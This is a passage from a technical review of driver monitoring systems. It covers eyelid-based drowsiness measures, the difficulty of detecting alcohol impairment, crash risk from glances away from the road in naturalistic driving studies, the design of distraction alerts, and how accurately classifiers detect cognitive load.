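Classifiers that learn from several signals can improve on any single measure. Abe's group kept 16 people awake for 38 hours and found that an algorithm combining several eye measures tracked slow reactions better than PERCLOS, but it needed electrodes near the eyes and a high-precision camera. In a simulator study of 72 drivers by McDonald and colleagues, which Abe also covers, a classifier trained on steering detected lane departures caused by drowsiness better than PERCLOS. Like other steering-based measures, the steering classifier is of little use at Level 2.

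The newest camera classifiers often detect something narrower than drowsiness. The network that Ersoy and colleagues trained, for example, classified eyes as open or closed. Better recognition of closed eyes makes PERCLOS more accurate, but it cannot make PERCLOS a better measure of impairment. Establishing how well PERCLOS measures impairment would take a test like the one Dinges ran, with sleep-deprived people and a reference that does not depend on the eyelids.

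### Open eyes, individual differences and late detection

Some sleepy drivers drive badly with their eyes open. In a study that Abe describes, 16 people aged 21 to 33 and 17 aged 50 to 65 drove for two hours on a closed track after 29 hours awake. A monitoring system from Seeing Machines, a supplier to carmakers, measured their eyelid closure. Both groups wandered more in their lane, but PERCLOS rose only in the younger group. Abe suggests that the older drivers became inattentive without starting to fall asleep. A DMS that relied only on eyelid closure would have failed to detect their impairment.

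People also differ in how strongly they react to lost sleep. In the 1998 experiment, six of the 14 men accounted for 69% of all lapses. Four of the men repeated the experiment six months later, and each man's drowsiness followed much the same course as before, according to *PERCLOS* (1998), a summary by the US Federal Highway Administration. If these differences are stable, a system could learn each driver's pattern, but it would need to recognise the driver and have recordings of that person both alert and sleepy.

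Eyelid measures also tend to react late. In a simulator study of 41 people, losing two to four hours of sleep did not change PERCLOS, and in Abe's 38-hour experiment it rose only after 18 hours awake. This limits how well laboratory results apply to ordinary drivers, who are far more likely to have slept five hours than to have missed a whole night. Automation may strengthen the signs of drowsiness. In a simulator, tired drivers had a higher PERCLOS with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance than when driving manually. On a real motorway in daytime, researchers found no such effect, and Abe suggests that the real danger may help keep drivers alert.

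A correct alert may also have little lasting effect. When Dinges's four returning volunteers received vibrations and spoken messages such as "stay awake, stay alert", their lapses did not fall much beyond the minute of the alert. However, the sample was very small, and the alerts came on a schedule rather than in response to what the men were doing. Tests of staged alerts, which grow stronger in steps, have been more encouraging. Brown, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program*, found that these improved drowsy drivers' lane keeping at least in the short term. The improvement may last long enough for a driver to reach a rest area, but not to finish a night drive.

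### How often an alarm is right

A correlation does not tell a driver whether to believe an alarm. For that, three numbers matter: how often drivers are sleepy, the detector's sensitivity (the share of sleepy periods it catches) and its false alarm rate (the share of alert periods it wrongly flags). If $p$ is the share of time the driver is sleepy, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

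$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

In a hypothetical example, a driver is sleepy 2% of the time, and a detector has a sensitivity of 40% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In 10,000 minutes of driving, the driver is sleepy for 200 minutes and alert for 9,800. The detector flags 80 of the sleepy minutes and 98 of the alert ones, so about 45% of its alarms (80 of 178) are correct, and it misses 120 sleepy minutes. The table varies one of these numbers at a time.

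| Illustrative case | Sleepy minutes flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 80 of 200 | 98 | 45% |
| Sensitivity 20% | 40 of 200 | 98 | 29% |
| Sensitivity 80% | 160 of 200 | 98 | 62% |
| False alarm rate 0.5% | 80 of 200 | 49 | 62% |
| False alarm rate 5% | 80 of 200 | 490 | 14% |
| Sleepy 0.5% of the time | 20 of 50 | about 100 | 17% |
| Sleepy 10% of the time | 400 of 1,000 | 90 | 82% |

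Either doubling the sensitivity or halving the false alarm rate raises the share of correct alarms to 62%. The first change detects twice as many sleepy minutes, and the second halves the number of false alarms. An alert driver gets a false alarm about every 100 minutes at a false alarm rate of 1%, and about every 20 minutes at 5%.

The bottom two rows show why a detector can look much better in a laboratory than on the road. If volunteers are sleepy half the time, as they may be in a sleep-deprivation study, about 98% of the starting detector's alarms are correct. If the same detector monitors a driver who is sleepy 0.5% of the time, five out of six alarms are false. A system could be more accurate if it required less evidence for an alarm at 3 a.m. or after hours of driving, when sleepiness is more likely, and more on a morning commute.

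The example assumes that the false alarm rate is the same for every group, which may not be true. Wierwille and Ellsworth expected fewer false alarms from fully alert drivers than from their sleep-deprived volunteers, because an alert driver is far from the alarm threshold. Sun, sunglasses and frequent head movements could raise the rate, so a driver may go weeks without a false alarm and then have several on one sunny afternoon.

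### Alcohol and other drugs

Crashes involving a driver at or above the US alcohol limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre of blood killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30% of all US traffic deaths, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress. Congress has ordered NHTSA to require that cars detect impairment without any action by the driver. Developers can try to measure alcohol in the driver's breath or through the skin, or infer impairment from how the driver looks and drives.

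Alcohol affects eye movements that cameras can record. A blood alcohol concentration of 0.03% to 0.05%, below the US limit, already interferes with voluntary eye movements and with the eyes' ability to follow a moving target, according to *Integration of Body Sensor Networks and Vehicular Ad-hoc Networks for Traffic Safety*. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Classification of Fatigued and Drunk Driving Based on Decision Tree Methods* also found that alcohol significantly changed drivers' average speed and the variability of their speed and lane position.

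Classifiers based on such signs have had very uneven results in research. *In-Vehicle Alcohol Detection Using Low-Cost Sensors and Genetic Algorithms* describes a system that combined an eye tracker with sensors for muscle activity, sweating and pulse, and was right 70% of the time in simulated driving. Another system, based on the car's movements, reached 75% to 98% accuracy, depending on the number of sensors. Because examples of drunk driving are difficult to collect, *DUIncoder* (2025) presents a model that learns from varied normal driving and then detects driving under the influence. However, illness, an unfamiliar car or a sleepless night can also make someone drive unusually. Methods that rely on the car's movements also lose much of their evidence at Level 2.

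The most encouraging recent result comes from Brown and colleagues, most of them at the University of Iowa, which runs a large driving simulator for NHTSA-funded research. They concluded that data available inside the vehicle are enough to detect impairment from alcohol, drowsiness and distraction and, "to a large degree", to tell the three apart. However, telling them apart in drivers whom researchers have deliberately impaired is easier than finding the rare drunk driver among all trips.

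NHTSA was much less optimistic about products in its February 2026 report to Congress. Two reviews in 2024 had found no commercially available technology that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, and NHTSA wrote that its findings had not changed materially. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is at or above the legal limit. Most camera systems are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden sickness, and NHTSA had identified one announced effort, by Seeing Machines, to bring camera-based alcohol detection to production cars. NHTSA judged the error rate of current technology near the legal limit to be unacceptably high.

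NHTSA is strict about accuracy because Americans make so many driving trips, an estimated 227 billion a year. It warned that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors. With one check on every trip, the number would be higher, about 227 million. NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one in 1,800 trips. A system that correctly classified 99.9% of both drunk and sober drivers would flag about 127 million drunk trips and 227 million sober ones, so only about 36% of its detections would be right. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different years. A false drowsiness alarm briefly annoys the driver, but a false alcohol detection could leave a sober person unable to drive home.

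Cameras also take longer to detect intoxication. A breath sensor could in principle give its result before the car moves, when preventing it from starting is fairly safe. A system that judges eye movements and lane keeping needs some minutes of driving first. By then the car is in traffic, and NHTSA warns that stopping it in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. Camera systems are also harder to test, because they need different tools from the prototype device NHTSA has built to imitate a drunk person's breath, and those tools do not yet exist.

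Alcohol is hard to tell from tiredness because both can slow a driver's reactions and make the car wander in its lane. They also often occur together. Knipling and Wierwille reported that police noted alcohol in about 12% of drowsy-driving crashes in 1992, a figure that mostly covered drivers over the legal limit. Drowsy-driving crashes peak between midnight and dawn, and someone driving home from a bar at 2 a.m. may be drunk, sleepy or both. A monitoring system cannot tell which from the driver's eyelids alone.

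In a study that Abe reviews, 15 healthy adults took either a benzodiazepine (a sedative often prescribed for anxiety or insomnia) or a placebo before driving a simulator. The drug raised their Johns scores and the share of time their eyes were closed, as lost sleep does. Of the eye measures, blink duration best identified the drives that ended in simulator crashes. A drowsiness monitor can therefore detect some drug impairment without identifying a drug as the cause. It would probably miss impairment from stimulants, because they do not make the eyelids droop.

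A driver whose eyes keep closing should stop whether the cause is drowsiness or alcohol, so the cause may not matter for a simple warning. It does matter for advice on what to do next. A short nap can help a tired driver, but a drunk driver may need many hours to become sober, so suggesting a coffee break would be bad advice.

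## Glance recordings and the detection of visual distraction

Researchers can make volunteers sleepy in a laboratory, but they cannot distract people on real roads to see whether they crash. To learn how dangerous it is to look away, they put cameras and sensors in people's cars and record their daily trips, including any crashes. Much of the evidence behind distraction alerts comes from two of these naturalistic driving studies, both American, in which people steered the cars themselves.

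### The 100-Car study

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) recorded 241 people driving 100 cars for more than a year, over nearly two million miles. The recordings included 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes with usable video. VTTI counted any contact that transferred measurable energy as a crash, so many of the crashes were minor. In a near-crash, someone had to brake or swerve almost as hard as the vehicle could.

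Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, coded where the driver was looking around each event, from five seconds before the trouble began (for instance, when the car ahead started to brake) to one second after. They left out events that were not the driver's fault. For comparison, they drew 20,000 six-second segments of uneventful driving and coded the glances in 5,000 of them.

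They expressed the risk as an odds ratio, which compares how common looking away was before trouble with how common it was in ordinary driving:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{A \times D}{B \times C}$$

Here $A$ is the number of crashes and near-crashes in which the driver looked away for a given time, and $B$ is the number in which the driver did not. $C$ and $D$ are the same two counts for segments of ordinary driving. Suppose that drivers looked away in 50 of 100 crashes and near-crashes, and in 300 of 900 ordinary segments. The odds ratio is (50 × 600) / (50 × 300) = 2, where a ratio of 1 would mean no difference in risk. Because these events are rare, a driver who looks away is about twice as likely to have one as a driver who does not, though the chance of a crash on any single glance is still tiny.

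Klauer and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.72 to 2.78) for at-fault crashes and near-crashes when drivers had looked away for more than 2 seconds in total. For shorter times, the odds ratio did not differ reliably from 1. They attributed 23% of these crashes and near-crashes to looking away for more than 2 seconds. This estimate is right only if looking away caused all the extra risk. Checking mirrors, blind spots or instruments was associated with a lower risk (odds ratio 0.45), probably because drivers who do this are alert.

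The 2 seconds are the total time spent looking away from the road during the 6-second window. A driver who looked at a phone three times for 0.8 seconds each is therefore in the same group as one who looked away once for 4 seconds. The group also includes totals from just over 2 seconds to the full 6, so the result cannot show whether risk jumps at 2 seconds or climbs steadily beyond it.

### How the comparison changes the estimate

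An odds ratio linking glances to crashes can be misleading when another factor affects both, a problem called confounding. In the 100-Car study, the drivers with the most inattention-related events were 25 years old on average, and those with the fewest were 39. If young drivers look away more and also judge gaps badly, some of the risk attributed to glances comes from inexperience.

Klauer and colleagues partly controlled for this by drawing more ordinary segments from cars with more events, so that the same drivers contributed much of the data on both sides of the comparison. They also found a correlation of 0.72 between a driver's number of inattentive ordinary segments and number of inattention-related crashes and near-crashes, and concluded that drivers with many such events had not simply been inattentive at unlucky moments. But because cars with many events also supplied many ordinary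 segments, the sampling would produce some of this correlation even if all drivers were equally inattentive.

Drivers tend to look down when the road ahead seems clear, so many glances in ordinary driving are well timed. The odds ratio may therefore underestimate the danger of a glance at a random moment.

One remedy is a case-crossover design, which compares each event with other moments when the same person was driving in similar conditions. *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data* (2010) used this design on the same recordings. It found an odds ratio of 38.7 for drowsiness, compared with between four and six in the 2006 analysis. The odds ratio for looking away for more than 2 seconds was lower than when events were compared with ordinary driving.

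| Recordings | Compared with | Odds ratio for more than 2 s off the road in total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car, 2006 analysis | Ordinary driving, weighted by each car's events | 2.19 | 1.72–2.78 |
| 100-Car, 2010 analysis | Ordinary driving | 2.1 | 1.7–2.8 |
| 100-Car, 2010 analysis | Matched moments | 1.6 | 1.3–2.0 |
| SHRP 2, rear-end events | Random moments | 2.0 | 1.2–3.2 |
| SHRP 2, rear-end events | Matched moments | 2.1 | 1.2–3.6 |

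The estimates for looking away are fairly stable, at roughly 1.6 to 2.2, and all their intervals lie above 1, so the link is unlikely to be due only to differences between drivers.

Including near-crashes may lower the risk estimates, because an event counted as a near-crash only if someone made an emergency manoeuvre. If a driver passed extremely close to another car and nobody noticed, the staff recorded a "proximity event", which Klauer and colleagues left out of their risk estimates. The analysis therefore excluded some of the least attentive drivers because they happened not to crash.

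### SHRP 2 and the timing of glances

The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) recorded more than 3,000 drivers at six American sites, over about 50 million miles. Victor, Dozza and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, studied rear-end crashes and near-crashes in which the recorded driver was following another car. They had only 20% to 30% of the eventual data, which gave them about 45 crashes.

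Victor and colleagues confirmed the 100-Car result, and then asked which moments matter most. The strongest single predictor was the share of time a driver looked away between 3 seconds and 1 second before the crash, or before the closest approach in a near-crash. A driver who looked away for all of those 2 seconds had an odds ratio of 5.9 compared with one who watched the road throughout. Looking away earlier was also associated with higher risk, but it did not improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for the last few seconds.

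Most of the drivers who crashed looked away just before the car ahead began to slow, rather than while the gap was already closing, and looked back too late to stop. Whether a driver crashed depended on how long the last glance lasted and how quickly the gap closed during it. A short glance was enough to cause a crash if the car ahead braked hard.

Most of the crashes that Victor and colleagues studied followed glances shorter than 2 seconds, even though longer glances are more dangerous, because short glances are much more common. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 glances are short and 50 are long, and that a long glance is five times as risky. The short glances would still account for 950 of every 1,200 crashes, or 79%. An alert that sounds after 2 seconds would come too late for most of the crashes in their study.

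Following distance gave better protection. Drivers who looked away almost never crashed if they were more than 2 seconds (about 56 metres at 100 km/h) behind the car in front when the last glance began. Many followed more closely than that, and they did not seem to leave much more room before looking away.

Victor and colleagues also found that combining crashes with near-crashes can understate the effect of looking away on crashes. For the share of time spent looking away in the six-second window, the odds ratio was 13.2 for crashes alone and 2.8 for near-crashes. The crash figure is imprecise because the study included few crashes, and most of those were minor. Victor and colleagues expect severe crashes to more often combine long glances with closing fast on the vehicle ahead. If so, alerts for long glances would prevent a larger share of deaths than of minor collisions.

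### From risk estimates to the 2-second guideline

In 2013 NHTSA issued guidelines for carmakers on screens and controls built into vehicles. According to Victor and colleagues, the guidelines treat a device as unsuitable for use while driving if operating it requires looking away from the road for more than 2 seconds at a time. The guidelines also set a 12-second limit on the total time a driver may look away from the road during a task, such as entering a destination. NHTSA based its test methods partly on the 2006 analysis of the 100-Car data. The carmakers' own guidelines also used a 2-second limit.

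The 2006 result does not directly support the limit on single glances, because Klauer and colleagues measured total time off the road. Later work provides better evidence that a long single glance is dangerous. In *How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road?*, Liang, Lee and Yekhshatyan compared 24 algorithms on the 100-Car data and found that the length of the current glance predicted risk better than the history of earlier glances.

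Evidence for the 12-second limit is weaker. Victor and colleagues could not test it properly because they had coded only the last 12 seconds before a crash. They found no added risk from accumulated glances in that window, but pointed out that a longer task gives more chances for a glance to coincide with sudden braking. A limit on total glance time therefore makes sense as a way to reduce exposure, even if later glances are no more dangerous than the first.

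NHTSA wrote these limits for the design of devices, whereas a DMS has to assess a glance while it is happening and determine whether to alert the driver.

### Three ways to decide when to alert

The simplest design is a timer that starts when the driver looks away from the road and sounds an alert at a set limit, such as 3 seconds. Even a brief look back at the road resets it, so a driver can read a long message in a series of short glances without setting it off.

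A cumulative count adds up the time the driver looks away from the road within a moving window, for instance the last 10 seconds, and alerts when the total reaches a limit such as 5 seconds. It detects repeated short glances but ignores their order, so it treats a driver who looks back at the road for a useful second between glances much like one who barely looks up.

An attention buffer takes account of how long the driver looks back at the road. The best-known example is AttenD, which Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström of the Swedish transport research institute VTI described in 2009. Its buffer holds up to 2 seconds and loses one second for every second the driver looks away from the areas relevant to driving. When the driver looks back, the buffer refills at the same rate after a delay of 0.1 seconds, which allows for the eyes to readjust. If the buffer runs empty, AttenD classes the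 driver as distracted. Drivers need to check the mirrors and speedometer, so the buffer starts to drain only when a glance at them lasts longer than a second.

In a hypothetical example, a driver looks at a phone four times for 1.5 seconds each, looking back at the road for half a second between glances. A timer that alerts when a single glance reaches 3 seconds never goes off. In AttenD, the first glance reduces the buffer from 2.0 to 0.5 seconds. The look back refills it by only 0.4 seconds, to 0.9, and the second glance empties it 2.9 seconds after the first glance began. A system that alerts when glances away total 5 seconds out of the last 10 does so during the fourth glance, at 6.5 seconds.

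With the same settings, other patterns give different results:

| Glance pattern | Timer | Cumulative count | AttenD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four 1.5 s glances, 0.5 s on the road between them | No alert | Alert at 6.5 s | Alert at 2.9 s |
| Five 1 s glances, 1.1 s on the road between them | No alert | Alert at 9.4 s | No alert |
| One 3.2 s glance | Alert at 3.0 s | No alert | Alert at 2.0 s |

AttenD allows the second pattern because the driver looks back long enough to refill the store each time. That is right if about a second is enough to take in the road again, which is probably true on an empty motorway but doubtful in dense city traffic.

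Crash data give the buffer some support. Victor and colleagues tested a measure of the driver's uncertainty about the road, which rises while the driver looks away and falls while they look back. Adding this measure and the length of the glances modestly improved a prediction based on the last few seconds before the crash, but they had set the rates of rise and fall by judgement. Nobody has shown from these recordings that a buffer would prevent more crashes than a well-chosen timer. A DMS can also combine the two designs, with one limit for long glances and another for repeated short ones.

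### Where to set the threshold

*In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration* (Han, Guo and Klauer, 2023) uses the SHRP 2 recordings to advise on alert timers. It counts glances at mirrors, windows and instruments as on-road, and compares drivers by their longest single off-road glance within six seconds.

On streets and highways with junctions or traffic signals, drivers whose longest glance away from the road lasted 2 to 3 seconds had an odds ratio of 7.2 for a crash, compared with drivers whose longest glance was no more than 2 seconds. For a longest glance of 3 to 4 seconds, the odds ratio was 18.7. Total time looking away from the road gave much lower odds ratios, 3.9 and 4.9. These results favour a timer on single glances, although the estimates for long glances are imprecise because such glances are rare.

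Han and colleagues then applied different timers to ordinary driving on these roads to see how often each would sound:

| Timer set at | One alert about every |
|---|---|
| 1.4 s | 1 minute |
| 2.0 s | 3 minutes |
| 2.7 s | 11 minutes |
| 3.0 s | 18 minutes |
| 3.7 s | 40 minutes |

They suggested 2.7 and 3.7 seconds as possible settings because risk at junctions rose more steeply beyond those points. They treated every alert in ordinary driving as a false alarm, which overstates the false alarms from the shorter timers. A driver who looks away for 2.5 seconds without incident has still taken a risk, and an alert might discourage the next such glance.

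Even so, drivers may not tolerate an alert every three minutes. A supplier of monitoring systems told Carsten and colleagues that truck drivers had found warnings after 2 seconds annoying. This is anecdotal, but the alert rates make it plausible. Carsten and colleagues preferred 3 seconds, while carmakers pressed for longer times in EU discussions. Euro NCAP and the EU have since set their own thresholds.

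### Looking in the right place at the right time

All three designs assume that a driver whose eyes are on the road is attending to it. But Carsten and colleagues describe how drivers doing a demanding mental task look more at the centre of the road and less to the sides. A timer then stays at zero and AttenD's store stays full, although the driver may miss a cyclist approaching from the side. Glance behaviour also did not fully account for the risk of phone use in the SHRP 2 data. Texting was more dangerous than the time spent looking away would predict, while talking on the phone was associated with fewer rear-end crashes and near-crashes.

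Where a driver should look changes from moment to moment. Someone changing lanes has to look at the mirror and over the shoulder, and someone turning right has to check for pedestrians. A system that accepts only looking straight ahead would discourage these glances, but one that counts a glance through any window as on the road would miss a driver watching a crash on the opposite carriageway. Studies also define off-road glances differently. Klauer and colleagues initially counted mirror glances as off the road and Han and colleagues did not, so their odds ratios are not directly comparable.

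The time that a driver can safely look away also varies. When drivers were turning at junctions, Han and colleagues found an odds ratio of 22.7 for a longest glance of 2 to 3 seconds, although only 0.3% of ordinary turns included a glance of more than 2 seconds. They recommended shorter timers at junctions and on roads with cross traffic. Victor and colleagues suggested linking a car's collision warning to the driver's gaze, so that the warning sounds earlier when the driver is looking away and stays quiet when the driver has already seen the danger. This would address the short, badly timed glances that a fixed timer misses.

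### Does the evidence carry over to Level 2?

Hands-free Level 2 systems work mainly on motorways, where the evidence on glances is most limited. On interstates and similar roads without traffic signals, Han and colleagues found an odds ratio of about 2.5 for a longest glance of 2 to 3 seconds, compared with 7.2 on other roads. Total time looking away from the road was not associated with higher risk there. Few crashes on these roads involved long glances, so these results are weak evidence that such glances are safe.

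Level 2 also changes how a glance leads to a crash. Adaptive cruise control keeps a steady gap and brakes when the car ahead slows. Victor and colleagues expected it to prevent many of the rear-end crashes they studied, because it had increased following distances in a European field trial. Taken alone, this benefit would justify a longer timer at Level 2 than in manual driving.

Drivers look away more when the car steers itself, as Carsten and colleagues found in their review. In manual driving, they time their glances to suit the traffic, and they are already steering when they look back. At Level 2, they must also notice when the automation has made a mistake, and the mistake may not be visible until the car starts to drift. A 3-second look at the navigation screen may therefore be more dangerous than in manual driving when the system follows a worn lane line towards a concrete barrier,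 though it may be safer when the car ahead brakes.

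## Experiments on detecting cognitive load

Glance timers cannot detect that a driver who is watching the road is absorbed in a difficult phone call. A DMS would have to estimate the driver's cognitive load to do so. Researchers study this by giving drivers a mental task, recording how their eyes and bodies respond, and training software to recognise the response.

### How researchers create and measure load

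The most common task is the n-back, in which the driver hears a series of digits and, after each one, says aloud the digit that came n places earlier. If the digits are 6, 9, 1 and 7, a driver doing the 2-back says "6" after hearing the 1 and "9" after hearing the 7. Smit (2020), in *Estimating Cognitive Load under Varying Light Intensity*, analysed simulator recordings of 54 people who heard four series of ten digits, with the digits 2.25 seconds apart, while they followed another car.

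Drivers can do the n-back without using their eyes or hands, and researchers can raise the load in steps. According to *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) and Eye tracking for Cognitive Load classification* (2024), people make more mistakes and report more effort as n increases. A driver on a phone call can stop talking when the traffic gets difficult, but the n-back keeps presenting digits.

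Researchers often use the detection response task to measure cognitive load during a drive. Every three to five seconds the driver gets a signal, such as a small light at the edge of their view or a vibration on the shoulder, and presses a button strapped to a finger. Slower presses and missed signals suggest that the driver has less mental capacity to spare. The method is sensitive, but it gives the driver an extra task, so it is useful in experiments but not in ordinary cars.

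Drivers can also rate their own load afterwards, usually on the NASA Task Load Index, which asks about mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. These ratings can't follow load from moment to moment. They can also be insensitive to differences in load. In one of Smit's two data sets, drivers rated mental demand at an average of 12.9 in light traffic and 13.5 in heavier traffic, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

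Most detection models use the assigned task as the label for a driver's cognitive load. A driver assigned the 2-back task is labeled as highly loaded even after giving up on it, and a driver with no task is labeled as unloaded even while worrying about money. Some of a model's apparent errors therefore come from incorrect labels.

### What changes in the body

Drivers under cognitive load narrow their gaze to the centre of the road and have wider pupils, a faster heartbeat and higher skin conductance. They usually blink more often during a memory task and less often during a visually demanding one.

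Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*, measured two of these signs with a driver monitoring camera made by Seeing Machines. In a simulator, 38 people supervised a hands-off Level 2 system, once with the 2-back and once without it. The 2-back reduced the vertical spread of their gaze from about 3.4° to 2.4°. Their pupils widened on average from 3.83 to 4.12 mm, and only three people's pupils shrank slightly. Variation in pupil size during each two-minute stretch was a less dependable sign. Goodridge and colleagues estimated that it would rise with load in 82% of drivers, compared with 90% for average pupil size.

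Goodridge and colleagues kept the simulated daylight constant, but light varies on real roads. According to Smit, load widens the pupil by up to about 0.5 mm, while changes in light can move it anywhere between 2 and 8 mm, so a tunnel or a row of trees could completely hide the effect of load. The effect is also small relative to a camera's resolution. If the eye is 30 pixels wide in the image, one pixel covers roughly a millimetre, so the average change of 0.285 mm is less than a third of a pixel. Detecting it would require a much higher resolution or averaging over many frames.

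Light also depends on where the driver looks. Drivers in Smit's experiment watched overtaking cars more often when they had no extra task, which brought the dark frame of the cockpit into view. This is partly why the measured light was 9% lower in the recordings without the task. A model trained on pupil size can therefore partly learn where drivers were looking.

The signs of cognitive load can also overlap with those of drowsiness. Smit used the share of time in which the eye tracker could not find the pupil as a version of PERCLOS. This share was 5.3% without a task and 7.2% during the 2-back, an increase that a monitor could mistake for drowsiness.

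| Sign | Usual change under load | Visible to a dashboard camera? | What disturbs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Narrows towards the road centre | Yes | Traffic, road layout, cruise control |
| Pupils | Widen by up to about 0.5 mm | Yes, with enough resolution | Light, emotion, differences between people |
| Blinks | More frequent in memory tasks | Yes | Drowsiness, dry air, visual demand |
| Heart rate | Rises | Not dependably; normally needs another sensor | Stress, exertion, caffeine |
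| Skin conductance | Rises | No | Heat, emotion |

A subtler sign of cognitive load is a change in the reflex eye movements that keep vision steady when the road shakes the driver's head. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021) describes a simulator experiment in which these movements departed further from a model's prediction as the n-back task increased mental load. Detecting them requires precise eye tracking because they are small.

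### Gaze in traffic and with cruise control

In *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025) tested whether narrower gaze still indicates cognitive load when traffic and the use of adaptive cruise control also vary. In a simulator, 29 people drove the same route six times, in three levels of traffic, with and without a voice asking them to add two-digit numbers. They could switch adaptive cruise control on and off. An infrared camera behind the steering wheel recorded their gaze, and the analysis covered about five minutes of highway in each drive.

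At first the results contradicted earlier research, because drivers looked at the centre of the road less in drives with sums (73.3% of the time) than in drives without them (76.1%). Halin and colleagues then separated the time drivers spent calculating, about seven seconds per sum, from the gaps between sums. In light traffic the horizontal spread of gaze was 6.6° during the sums and 8.1° between them. Drivers narrowed their gaze while calculating but looked around more widely afterwards, perhaps to catch up on what they had missed. A DMS that averaged gaze over several minutes could therefore classify a busy driver as unusually free to look around.

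Cruise control narrowed drivers' gaze about as much as the sums did. The horizontal spread was 7.3° with it on and 8.7° with it off, so a DMS that treated narrow gaze as a sign of cognitive load might flag drivers for using cruise control. Drivers chose when to use it, possibly on easier stretches, so the road may explain some of the difference. Earlier research had found a wider spread of gaze in Level 2 than in manual driving. Halin and colleagues suggest that their drivers looked ahead because they still had to steer.

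A statistically reliable difference can still be of little use for judging one driver. The 2.8-point gap in time spent looking at the road centre is small compared with the standard deviation between drives, about 13 points. If the values follow a bell curve, the best single threshold would correctly sort drives with and without arithmetic only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing drivers with their own normal behaviour could improve accuracy.

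### How accurately models classify load

An influential early study, *Cognitive Load Estimation in the Wild* (Fridman, Reimer and colleagues, 2018), used video of 92 people driving on real roads while doing a task at one of three levels of difficulty. The software found one of the driver's eyes in six-second clips and classified the load with two methods, one that tracked the position of the pupil and one that fed the eye images to a neural network. According to Smit, the pupil method was right 77.7% of the time. The neural network was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

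In *CLERA*, Ding, Terwilliger, Fridman and colleagues (2023) tested methods on a harder set of recordings, with more varied lighting and camera positions. It had 212 clips, each 30 seconds long, of 81 drivers doing either an easy or a hard version of the n-back in a real car. They used the 2018 procedure of repeatedly splitting the data across drivers, so each model was tested on people it had not seen in training. The pupil method now got 62.0%, although it had only two levels to choose between and guessing would get about 50%. Their own network, which learned to find the eyes and classify load together, reached 66.6%. The gap is about ten clips out of 212, so it is weak evidence that the newer method is better. They did not report how the 86.1% network performed on these recordings, so these figures don't show how much of its accuracy it would have kept.

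Smit's thesis, written with Porsche, shows that results depend heavily on whether a model is tested on new drivers. Smit tried to correct for light with a camera on the drivers' eye-tracking glasses, which estimated the brightness around the point where they were looking. A model using pupils, gaze and light distinguished between no task, 1-back and 2-back with 92.5% accuracy when tested on randomly chosen six-second segments held back from training. Adding the light measurements to a model without gaze raised its accuracy from 74.8% to 85.9%.

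But the same people appeared in both training and test data. When Smit tested the models on people they had not seen, accuracy fell to between 35% and 37%, close to the 33.3% expected from random guessing and slightly below the 38.6% from always answering "1-back", the most common label. Smit attributes this to the models relying on differences between individuals, such as natural pupil size. A car could learn its owner's normal pupil size, but it would need measurements in different kinds of light and a way to detect when the owner was not under load.

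Models can do better on new people in simpler conditions. *Towards a Cross-Participant Cognitive Load Classification Using Eye Tracking and Deep Learning* reports over 75% accuracy, and up to 85%, in separating low from high n-back levels using pupil and gaze data from 89 people. The models were tested on people who were not in the training data, but the participants were only doing the n-back.

Qiu and colleagues tested how much heart rate and skin conductance add to video in their classifier of driver demand. Because 89% of their test cases were high-demand, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on low-demand and high-demand cases. Random guessing gets 50%. The classifier got 74.6% with video alone, 54.5% with body signals alone, and 91.0% with both.

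The system's result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that knew only which scenario the driver was in reached a balanced accuracy of 90.9%. The labels came from the scenarios, so recognising the scenario was nearly enough to predict them. Adding the system's scores to the scenario raised balanced accuracy to 92.4%, which suggests that the sensors contributed a little. Qiu and colleagues therefore call the task scenario-induced demand recognition and do not claim to measure workload itself.

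| Work | Drivers | Labels | Accuracy | Chance | Were the test drivers new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridman and colleagues | 92, real roads | Three task levels | 86.1% | 33.3% | Yes, by Ding and colleagues' account |
| Smit, segments mixed | 54, simulator | No task, 1-back, 2-back | 92.5% | 33.3% | No |
| Smit, drivers kept apart | 54, simulator | No task, 1-back, 2-back | 35–37% | 33.3% | Yes |
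| Ding and colleagues | 81, real car | Easy or hard n-back | 66.6% | About 50% | Yes |
| Qiu and colleagues | Recordings with video and body signals | Low or high demand, set by scenario | 91.0% (balanced) | 50% | Not stated |

*When Context Dominates* (2026) describes an even larger set of sensors. Volunteers wore body sensors for seven days before a simulator session. During the session, cabin cameras, an eye tracker and a device that measures blood oxygen in the brain recorded them. The week of data could supply the personal baseline that Smit's models lacked, but this analysis uses only the simulator session.

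### Whether talking and thinking cause crashes

Detecting cognitive load is useful only if load makes driving more dangerous, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Laboratory studies have generally found harmful effects. *Cognitive load in cyclists while navigating in traffic* summarises research in which drivers under load braked later, noticed fewer events and could not remember cyclists they had passed. *Multitasking While Driving* points to impaired driving even when the extra task made hardly any visual demands. However, some experiments have found that drivers keep their lane better under load.

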